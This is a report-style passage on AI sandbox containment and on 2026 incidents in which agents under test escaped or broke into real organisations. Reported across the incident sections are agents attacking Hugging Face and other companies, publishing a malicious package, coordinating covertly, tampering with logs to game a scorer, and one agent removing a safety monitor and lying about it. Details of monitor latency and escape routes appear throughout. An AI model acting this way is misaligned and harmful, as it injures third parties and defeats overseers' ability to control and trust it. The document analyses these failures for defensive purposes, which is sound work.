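Defence in depth may be a quicker way to reach very low failure rates. If two layers each fail once in 100 runs, and their failures are independent, both fail in the same run once in 10,000. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general rule of multiplying the layers' failure probabilities, and notes that the result needs correcting when the failures are not independent.

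The correction can be large. Suppose that some shared cause defeats both layers at once in one run in 1,000, and that the layers otherwise fail independently as before. The probability of a joint failure is then

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0011,

or 11 in 10,000, which is about eleven times worse. A third independent layer that fails once in 100 runs would barely help if the shared cause defeated it too, because the total would only fall from 11 in 10,000 to 10. Halving the frequency of the shared cause would bring it down to 6.

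*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example, with ten protections that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten fail once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, this happens one time in ten, so one protection works as well as ten and the other nine add nothing.

In a sandbox, a shared cause might be one administrator password that opens both layers, or one configuration file that sets both the container's network and the firewall. Two nested containers can depend on the same host kernel. Putting a container inside a virtual machine removes that dependency, and Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to do this. People and models can also be shared causes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) warns that when similar AI models write, defend and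 test the same software, they may all miss the same flaws. An evaluator who had one model write and then check a sandbox's configuration would have the same problem.

### When the tested system searches for weaknesses

Both calculations assume that failures happen at random and at a fixed rate. That is reasonable for disk failures, but it overstates the security of a sandbox when the AI system inside is searching for a way out.

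A flaw in a sandbox's software is present in every run, but agents may not find it. An unchanged sandbox could hold for 10,000 runs because no agent found the flaw, then fail in nearly every run once agents knew about it. Across SandboxEscapeBench as a whole, success rose steadily each time the token budget was multiplied, and Marchand and colleagues warn that a lack of successes at one budget doesn't rule out a weakness. A newer model may search better at any budget. The bound of 3 in 10,000 from the clean record therefore applies at most to the models, budgets and configurations tested, and the next model may have a much higher escape rate.

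Multiplying the layers' failure rates is also unreliable when an agent searches for a way through, because both rates depend on the agent's skill. Suppose one model in 100 can break both layers and the other 99 can break neither. Each layer fails for one model in 100, as before, but both also fail together for one in 100, a hundred times the rate that multiplication predicts. Better models make this worse by raising both failure rates at once. Unlike random faults, a searching agent will also concentrate on whatever the layers have in common, if it can find it.

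Evaluators can have each new model attack a nested copy of the sandbox before they rely on the real one, with at least as large a budget as the later test will allow. This would provide evidence about the new model rather than an older one, but it would not detect a model that deliberately held back. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) proves that no finite assessment can rule out an adversary that behaves normally until it has passed.

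## Tests that reached real systems, January to July 2026

In 2026, several AI systems under test attacked real organisations while trying to finish their tasks. Between 21 July and 18 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI, Meta and Google disclosed or confirmed such cases, all from tests of hacking skill. The testers had assumed either that a service inside the boundary gave no route out, that the network was closed, or that a model with open network access would keep to its task.

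### A shared service that led outside

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack. OpenAI (2026) states that the environment gave the models no direct internet access. Each run had its own container. According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the containers got software from a package service that the company hosted, so that they would not need to contact public registries.

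The package-store example had nearly the same layout, in which many runs could reach one store that had its own connection to the outside. Both properties in that example failed at OpenAI. Agents in different runs exchanged messages through the service, so the runs were not separate. Agents also used a previously unknown flaw in the service to reach the internet, so the sandbox was not sealed.

The problem had grown over two months, starting in training runs. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet from online documents, but its network access was blocked. It searched for a long time for another way, and tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service. Four days later, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the service asking for it. Other agents found notes like this and began leaving their own. They didn't have to exploit a flaw to do this, because OpenAI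 had given the agents a shared login for the service.

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this at the time. Around 26 May, one team noticed message-board activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board and as a way into other systems, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed the service, responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

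The rebuild had dealt with the flaws responders knew about but kept the service and its outside connection. The agents found another flaw and were back on the internet just after midnight on 8 July. They suspected that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, held the solutions to their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder.

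Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data was affected. It recognized its own link to the intrusion on 20 July, a day after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's research systems. In that attack, agents read 956 stored secrets and may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data.

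The outside review *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on six days of work at OpenAI by two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. In a summary of the review, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. According to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

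Greenblatt also reports that the agents developed a way to cheat on ExploitGym as a whole within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept the results, partly by tampering with logs. Singh and colleagues had distinguished between breaching a sandbox's containment and corrupting its evidence, and these agents attempted both. OpenAI found that none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors used.

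According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms of the review and limited it to the week of the attack, which left out the warnings in May and June. The reviewers used AI models to analyse the records, and Wijk said the models accepted the agents' own reasoning too readily. Most of the public account of the earlier months comes from OpenAI.

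### A network that was open by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six runs, grouped into three incidents, a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking skills for their developers, built the environments for all six. A misconfiguration had left the network open, contrary to the prompts. Each task was to find a flag on another machine, and no prompt limited where the model could look.

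The rate of six runs in 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500, is a poor estimate of the risk. Four of the six runs were attempts at the same scenario and hit the same company, so they are closer to three independent failures than to six. The review also missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's alignment assessment of 9 September describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts, in which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The search found no other case of similar severity.

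Seven known runs out of 481 million is a reassuring but meaningless rate, because the wider search covered many runs unrelated to hacking. A more useful figure would be the share of runs that led to break-ins when the network was open and the model could not complete its task as intended.

The models in the first three incidents behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real:

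- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its intended target, a fictional company, and then came across a real company with almost the same name. In all four runs its reasoning acknowledged that the system was real, and it continued. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of real data. In one run it also deleted a user's account.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but decided that the internet it saw was simulated. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter that company's database.
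- An internal research model lost its target when the environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into outsiders' systems. It stopped when it recognised a real company.

In July, Anthropic saw this as a possible sign that newer models respond better, though it warned against concluding much from three cases. Its later experiments weakened the evidence further. When it replayed the research model's run from the moment of recognition, for up to 10 more actions, the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

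In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It recognised that the task was impossible and tried to end it, but the command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's harness. It tried to end the task seven more times. Meanwhile, it broke into a third party's machine, changed its settings and read one person's personal information.

Meta confirmed a case on 5 August. Willison (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying a misconfiguration by Irregular had "inadvertently allowed one of our models access to the internet". The model then exploited a weakness in another company's systems. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites a person familiar with the matter who said the model also changed those systems. Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI*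 (2026) reports Meta's position that the incident was neither a sandbox escape nor a sophisticated attack.

Google's case happened in May but became public on 18 September. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Irregular had again left internet access open, and the fictional target again shared its name with a real business. The Gemini model entered three companies' systems, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in public repositories. Irregular told Google in late July, and Google disclosed the incident only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

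Google argued that disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no damage and had disconnected each time it detected its mistake. It compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company invites outsiders to test its systems and pays them to report weaknesses. The comparison is weak because these three companies had not invited anyone to test theirs.

### Access granted on purpose

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, explains that the institute had given agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber work. The incident did not depend on an unknown flaw. The agents ran in virtual machines that separated them from the institute's other systems, and none tried to break out.

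The institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

The difference is striking, but the runs were not fully independent, which is another failure of separation. One agent posted messages on a public website offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the posts and used them.

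In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases the outcome had depended on an alert person, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

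The sandbox allowed access to effectively the whole internet, so the agents could act against outsiders without breaching its boundary. AISI had judged this level of access acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough.

### How long it took to notice

| Case | Assumption that proved false | First relevant act | Noticed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
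| OpenAI | The package service gave agents no route to the internet | 8 July, after the rebuild | 19 July | A security alert about other activity by agents |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | The network was closed | April | 24 July | A review after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | The network was closed | January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| Meta | The network was closed | Not published | Not published | Not published |
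| Google | The network was closed | May | Late July | A warning from Irregular |
| AISI | Agents with internet access would keep to the task | 25 July | 28 July | A security alert about outgoing data |

AISI had the shortest delay, and it ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But its monitoring was for general security and did not cover the test itself. OpenAI's delay was longer than the 11-day figure, because a team had seen agents on the internet in May.

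The affected organisations did not reliably give warning either. Hugging Face noticed its intruders, but the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a sandbox is sealed.

The rule of three, which gives an upper limit on the failure rate when tests show no failures, assumes that evaluators would notice a failure if one happened. Before its review, Anthropic could have reported no known break-ins in its 141,006 runs, and the rule would have put the rate below about 1 in 47,000. But nobody had been checking most of these transcripts closely, and the review found twice that rate.

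### Tasks that could not be solved

In many of these cases, the agent could not complete its task in the intended way. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 (22%) of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

This doesn't prove that the lack of a solution caused the behaviour. Agents work longer on very hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. A task that no model has solved may also be solvable, although the benchmark's creators say that some may be impossible.

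Anthropic's experiments are more informative because they changed one thing at a time. Anthropic replayed the research model's run with an added instruction that the model could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason. When the replay began just after the target had gone down, the model gave up within four turns every time. It gave up within 10 turns only 40% of the time when the replay began later, while the model was already considering whether the internet was real. The early Opus 4.6 is a real example of the same problem, since it kept trying to quit but had no working way to do so.

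In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. Agents also went out of bounds in runs where they had the instructions they needed, so unsolvable tasks are only part of the explanation. A working way to give up is easy to provide and seems likely to prevent some incidents, but it doesn't protect against an agent that still expects to succeed.

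### The dispute over cause

The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google were misconfigurations, but AISI had opened the network deliberately. All of the summer's events are nonetheless often described as misconfigurations. Willison quotes a news report that presented Meta's "inadvertent error" as similar to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and Reuters later listed OpenAI among the companies with incidents linked to Irregular.

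According to OpenAI's account of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ran the environment itself, and the agents discovered and used a previously unknown flaw in the package service. In August, Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguished this vulnerability from the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic.

An unknown vulnerability only partly explains what happened on 8 July. OpenAI had chosen to give many runs a shared service with an outside connection. It had seen agents reach the internet through that service in May and take control of the service in early July. The flaw used on 8 July was new, but agents had used the same route before. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response.

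Some politicians rejected misconfiguration as an excuse even where it had occurred. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) called misconfigurations by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and argued for federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

Anthropic's view of how far the models' behaviour was to blame changed between July and September. In July, it called its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model's own aims or judgement are at fault. The company argued that Claude had been told to attack a simulated target and had reasonably taken what it found for part of the simulation. By 31 August, it was describing a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. In the September assessment, it judged the behaviour misaligned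 and withdrew its earlier confidence about what Claude had believed, because that confidence had rested on Claude's own statements.

The assessment identifies two faults: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, in which it continues the task despite possible harm. One piece of evidence for bias is that Mythos 5 labelled only 1% of what it encountered as signs of the real internet. When Anthropic showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, they classified 79% as coming from real systems. This comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the fresh copies had not read a prompt stating that there was no internet access.

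The replays are stronger evidence. Anthropic added signs that the internet was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If a mistaken belief had been the main cause, correcting it should have changed the model's actions. Telling the model directly that the host was on the public internet did stop it from publishing its package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

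Opus 4.7 had a different weakness. It already accepted that its target was real but assumed it had permission, so more evidence that the target was real made no difference. In the unmodified replays, it acted against the real company about 69% of the time. This fell to about 23% when the company's system displayed a notice forbidding access, and to zero when the operator sent a message forbidding it.

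These results come from replays that begin partway through a run, often with another AI model imitating the outside systems, so the percentages may not hold in a fresh test. The pattern is still evidence against a purely operational explanation. The open network made it possible for Opus 4.7 to reach a real company, but it does not explain why the model attacked a site it knew was real without checking whether it was allowed to.

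Google took nearly the opposite view of its own case. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, said the model had "acted appropriately". If Gemini did stop in all three cases, that is better than what Opus 4.7 did. But it stopped only after entering real systems, and Anthropic's replays show that a single well-timed stop is weak evidence of what a model would usually do.

AISI says the evidence about its agents' beliefs is mixed, and describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The security writer Bruce Schneier takes a similar view, calling it "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026).

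OpenAI treated its incident as both an operational and an alignment problem, and its technical report gives separate lessons for each. The main security lesson is that blocking direct internet access is not enough if agents can reach a shared service with its own internet connection. On alignment, OpenAI attributes the incident to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments.

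It also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour. For example, one agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model that did most of the hacking.

Anthropic tested the same idea by training a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, while the model it started from misbehaved less. Training that rewards cheating is therefore a plausible cause of the OpenAI incident. The case is weaker for Mythos 5, because Anthropic found no single source of its biased reasoning, which did not become more frequent during training.

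## Rebuilding containment and the dispute over air gaps, August to December 2026

On 20 July, the day it linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI blocked all ExploitGym runs. It also required a microVM for every job in its research containers, denied those jobs all outbound network access and soon removed the package service. These emergency measures held up ordinary research as well as dangerous tests, so OpenAI needed a design that would let work resume. It described one in its technical report of 26 August.

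### The new layers and the assumptions they replaced

The new design assumes that agents may take over any single job, service or machine, perhaps through an unknown flaw, and requires the other layers to contain them anyway.

| Layer | Earlier assumption | What contradicted it in July |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines for high-risk and untrusted code | A container keeps an agent away from the machine underneath | Two agents separately took control of the machine that held their sandboxes |
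| Network isolation at the sandbox and again at the cluster | Blocking direct connections keeps a run offline | The block stopped an agent's direct attempt, but the agent then got out through the package service |
| Removal or hardening of shared services | A service that fetches packages gives agents no route of their own | Agents used the service to exchange messages and reach the internet |
| No job can change its own boundary | Agents will not gain the privileges needed to change the network | Agents with administrator control of a cluster may have exposed part of it to the internet |
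| Monitoring of all tests that use tools | Evaluations are less risky than training runs and staff use | The monitors that read models' reasoning were not running on these tests |

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the requirement for stronger isolation covers both the agent's own commands and any software that the agent could compromise through its output. That would presumably include a grader that opens the agent's files. But a virtual machine alone wouldn't have prevented the July attack, because the agents reached the internet through a service they had permission to use.

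That is why the network has its own two layers of controls, one at the sandbox and one in the infrastructure of the cluster, the group of computers on which the jobs run. An agent that took over its virtual machine would still have to get past the cluster's controls. OpenAI aims to ensure that compromising one job or one supporting service is never enough to gain internet access.

The design bans "transitive" as well as direct internet access for high-risk jobs. In the package-store example, this means removing every path from A to X, including the one through P. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that these jobs still need.

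The rule about changing boundaries is also needed because a firewall is little use against an agent whose administrator account can rewrite the firewall's settings. Separate gateways and firewalls now enforce the limits, and OpenAI has added controls to stop a compromised job or service from opening new paths. It has also added tripwires, as well as automatic probes that check whether the controls still work.

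The rebuilding delayed other work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the company's first pause in development over safety concerns. OpenAI acted partly because of the attack on Hugging Face and partly because it had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking skill in its own safety policy.

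### The September breach

On 20 September, a research model in training used a misconfiguration to get limited internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had taken 11 days.

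NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that the run did not stop automatically, as it should have, and that this left staff confused about whether it should stop at all. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Under a rule OpenAI had announced in August, staff were expected to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a severe alert was a false alarm.

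OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. The breach was small, but it casts doubt on the August design, which was supposed to have no single point of failure. Either the run lacked one of the two network layers, or one mistake got through both. In the second case, the layers would have had a shared cause of failure, which makes two layers little better than one.

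### Training without the live internet

On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* announced stronger containment based on offline environments. The company said it would "conduct frontier model training with no internet access", and gave its models a cached copy of parts of the web instead. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI also considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluation.

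OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the resulting boundary as three layers. Sandboxes limit the model's privileges, virtual machines separate each job from the computer it runs on, and network and cloud perimeters cut the entire cluster off from the internet. In August, OpenAI still allowed some research jobs to fetch live pages, case by case. A rule for the whole cluster is easier to get right because no one has to choose a setting for each job.

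However, Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that after the July attack OpenAI kept some of the cluster's connections for metrics, logging and authentication. Metrics and logs let staff and monitoring systems follow a run from elsewhere. OpenAI's own testing agents found flaws in almost every one of these services, as well as a way for agents on isolated machines to communicate covertly.

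OpenAI patched the flaws, tightened the network restrictions and added monitoring for covert communication. But the underlying problem will remain as long as people want to supervise runs from outside. A logging service, like the old package service, connects many jobs to something beyond their own machines. Removing it would isolate the jobs better but make a breach harder to notice.

OpenAI intends to keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget points out that the company has not explained what those safeguards would be.

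### Monitoring and the 35-second halt

OpenAI's monitoring works in stages. Small detectors examine the model's internal activity at every token it generates. They pass anything suspicious to other models, which read the model's reasoning and tool calls. Automated investigators, which use more compute, can review the full record. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams.

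OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors (running a model to produce output). A test that needed 1,000 processors to run its models would need about 200 more to monitor them. The figure varies a lot between jobs. The extra compute is a substantial burden, though a small one compared with stopping frontier training for 11 days.

In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for halting research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

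1. A new job requests an identification number from Control Room.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job may continue.
4. If a monitor or a member of staff has ordered the job to stop, Control Room records it as terminated and the engine refuses all further requests.

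The halt takes effect within 35 seconds of the order. The delay occurs because the engine briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each one afresh, and OpenAI is trying to eliminate it. If Control Room fails, the engine refuses every request, which is known as failing closed.

The main improvement is that carrying out the order no longer depends on the job's own code. Research code varies from job to job and changes often, but all requests for model output pass through a few common routes.

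In the Hugging Face attack, agents acted about once every 12 seconds. At that rate, agents could take about three more actions before the halt took effect. They could have taken more than 700 in the two and a half hours that the September run continued.

But the 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to act. Even if the person who reviewed September's alert had ordered a halt at once, the run would have continued for nearly 20 minutes after the breach. The halt also stops only model output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the job's other processes may keep running, so a program an agent had already started might continue until somebody shut down the sandbox.

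### Safety cases for containment

Every research job in which a model acts as an agent now needs an approved safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases.

A case for the claim that no agent in a particular run can reach the live internet would need evidence that the virtual machine contains the agent, that the settings on both network layers match the design, and that none of the remaining services provides a way out. In September, the evidence about settings would have been wrong. The flaws that OpenAI's testing agents found would have undermined the evidence about services. Under the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues, either problem would have defeated the claim,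 however strong the virtual machine was.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, admits that the company can't yet write safety cases to the standard of aviation or nuclear power. It calls them an "aspirational north star" and attributes the difficulty to the unpredictable complexity that each new level of capability brings. Six weeks later, Control Room was requiring a safety case for every agent job. The approved cases are therefore probably much less rigorous than the name suggests.

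The cases are still useful if they make researchers write down what each job may reach, because someone can then check the list against the real configuration. OpenAI names its Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board as the reviewers, and no outsider has to approve a case.

### Anthropic's changes

Anthropic concluded from its July incidents that it had relied largely on one layer, the configuration of the environment. It paused hacking tests of unreleased models, both its own and those of outside partners, and resumed them with more protections.

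One is a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape a test environment, and for unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. This is faster than waiting for staff to order a halt, but it works only on attempts the classifier detects. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal hacking tests to stronger isolation and uses its models to search that isolation for weaknesses.

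Automated monitors reviewed the records of recent internal tests of unreleased models. They found no case of a model breaking through the sandbox boundary in tests that used Anthropic's own sandbox software. They did find various misconfigurations that models had used, but none had led to the compromise of an outside system.

The new practices for outside evaluators probably matter more, since the July incidents happened in a partner's environment. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the interface through which evaluators use the model, and the keys for that interface stay outside the sandbox. Evaluators have to verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape beforehand, without internet access, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, much like the nested arrangement in SandboxEscapeBench.

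Two more of the practices respond to failures earlier in the year. Evaluators must confirm that each task is solvable in principle. Prompts should state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claiming that there is no access, because an instruction still applies if the network turns out to be open.

Anthropic also began limiting its newest models' access to the live internet two weeks before OpenAI's October announcement, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, which cites TechCrunch.

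### The dispute over air gaps

Some security specialists think controls on a connected network will never be enough. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) reports that experts think air gaps may be essential for testing the models most skilled at hacking, because OpenAI's agents got past ordinary network restrictions. The analysts Jessica Ji and Rafe Pilling also argue for much stricter isolation or a full air gap.

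The events of 2026 support the case for air gaps. None of the mistakes at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could have given an agent internet access if the machines had been physically disconnected from outside networks.

The main objection to air gaps is their expense and inconvenience. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that air-gapping AI data centres would require research teams to be at data centres around the world. According to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*, he also questioned whether the extra security would justify this. The doubt is strongest for a company acting alone, which would bear the whole burden while its competitors' agents stayed online. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about its own pause, saying that it was costly and that the company chose it without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

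Adler's objection is about whole data centres, where companies train models for months and many researchers need access. An adversarial stress test is much smaller, and the machines an agent attacks in a hacking test could easily fit in one room with no outside connection.

The model is harder to isolate because it needs specialised hardware. If it stays in its usual data centre, the test needs at least one connection to it, the one that Anthropic's guidance allows. Removing that connection requires a copy of the model inside the air-gapped environment. A developer could do this for its own most dangerous tests, but an outside evaluator would have to receive the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and protect them from theft. Full air gaps are therefore least practical for evaluators like Irregular, whose environments were the ones left open at Anthropic, Meta and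 Google.

Even with an air gap, agents on the same cluster could communicate with each other, and people would still read and use what the model produced. Without outgoing logs, the staff who monitor and halt a run would have to be on site.

The cost argument seems convincing for most training but weak for a developer's own hacking tests with refusals turned off. Those tests are the most dangerous and among the easiest to move. OpenAI's current design is a compromise in which the model has no live internet access, but the people and systems that supervise it keep some connections.

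### Evidence that the new design works

Most of the public evidence comes from OpenAI. The most credible parts are the unflattering ones, because the company had little reason to invent flaws in its own supporting services. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, also discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system.

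These findings show that the search for flaws was skilled, so if the same kind of search now failed, that would be fairly strong evidence that the repairs work. OpenAI says it now runs such attacks continuously, so the most useful thing it could publish is how often they still succeed and with what budget.

The evidence about monitoring is mixed. When OpenAI replayed the records of the July attack, the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had studied that attack and tuned its monitoring to catch that behaviour, so the replay was probably an easy test. The September alert is better evidence because the event was new. However, it is only one case, and breaches that the monitors missed would not appear in the record. Agents may also interfere with monitoring. In October, OpenAI disclosed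 that an agent doing internal coding work had removed a safety monitor and then lied about it.

There is even less evidence about Control Room. OpenAI has published no independent test results, and CIOL notes that the company has not said how often it has used the system or how many halts followed false alarms.

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has made agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose staff will have access to its internal models, code and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will examine whether selected models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would catch them. Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. The projects are valuable,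 but as ITPro describes them, none tests whether the sandbox can contain a model.

### Rules for test environments

Existing laws apply to test environments only partly. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company responds to a California law on frontier AI and to the EU's AI Act. Its risk processes cover released models, but they cover internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. The July attack seems to fit that exception, but much depends on how OpenAI interprets the exception, since a prototype that the company never meant to release did most of the hacking.

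Governments have started to pay attention to containment. The Australian government, one of whose websites OpenAI's agents hacked, has published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) reports that US lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August. OpenAI has also agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls under an accord with the White House. California has sued the company, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

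A legal requirement would need a way to tell an adequate sandbox from a poor one. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, argues that almost no existing standard does this. The risk framework from NIST, the US standards institute, covers how organisations manage risk, and RAND's five security levels cover the theft of model weights.

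The piece recommends a draft taxonomy from March 2026 that scores the strength of seven parts of a sandbox separately, including its network boundary and its handling of passwords. A limit scores 0 if it isn't enforced, 1 if the program inside can ignore it, 2 if the program can't bypass it but an operator could reconfigure it, 3 if the kernel enforces it irreversibly, and 4 if it is built into the structure of the system. A network that one wrong setting can open would score no more than 2, and most of the boundaries that failed in 2026 were of this kind. But the draft is still under review, and Coder has a commercial interest in the subject.

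OpenAI's leaders also want shared standards. Around the start of December, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that companies be required to show they have adequate safeguards before a new model passes an agreed level of capability. They left open who would enforce this and what role governments would play. Their suggested criteria for the first level focus on how well people can monitor a model and would not by themselves require a sealed sandbox.

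## Simulated worlds and whether behaviour in them carries over, 2023 to 2026

A sandbox needs an environment for the agent to act in. Testing an assistant that pays bills, for example, requires a bank, and using a real one would put money at risk. Evaluators therefore use emulated environments, which keep the test harmless but make the result harder to interpret, since an agent may treat an imitation bank differently from a real one.

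### What happens in an emulated tool call

Suppose an agent has to pay a £300 invoice from an account that holds £500. It has one tool for transferring money and another for checking the balance.

1. The model emits a tool call with the payee and the amount.
2. The harness passes the call to an emulator instead of a bank.
3. The emulator returns a plausible result, such as a confirmation with a reference number, and the simulated balance falls to £200.
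4. The harness adds the result to the prompt, and the model carries on as if it had made the payment.

If the agent pays the wrong company, the only consequence is a wrong entry in a test record, which the graders can look for afterwards.

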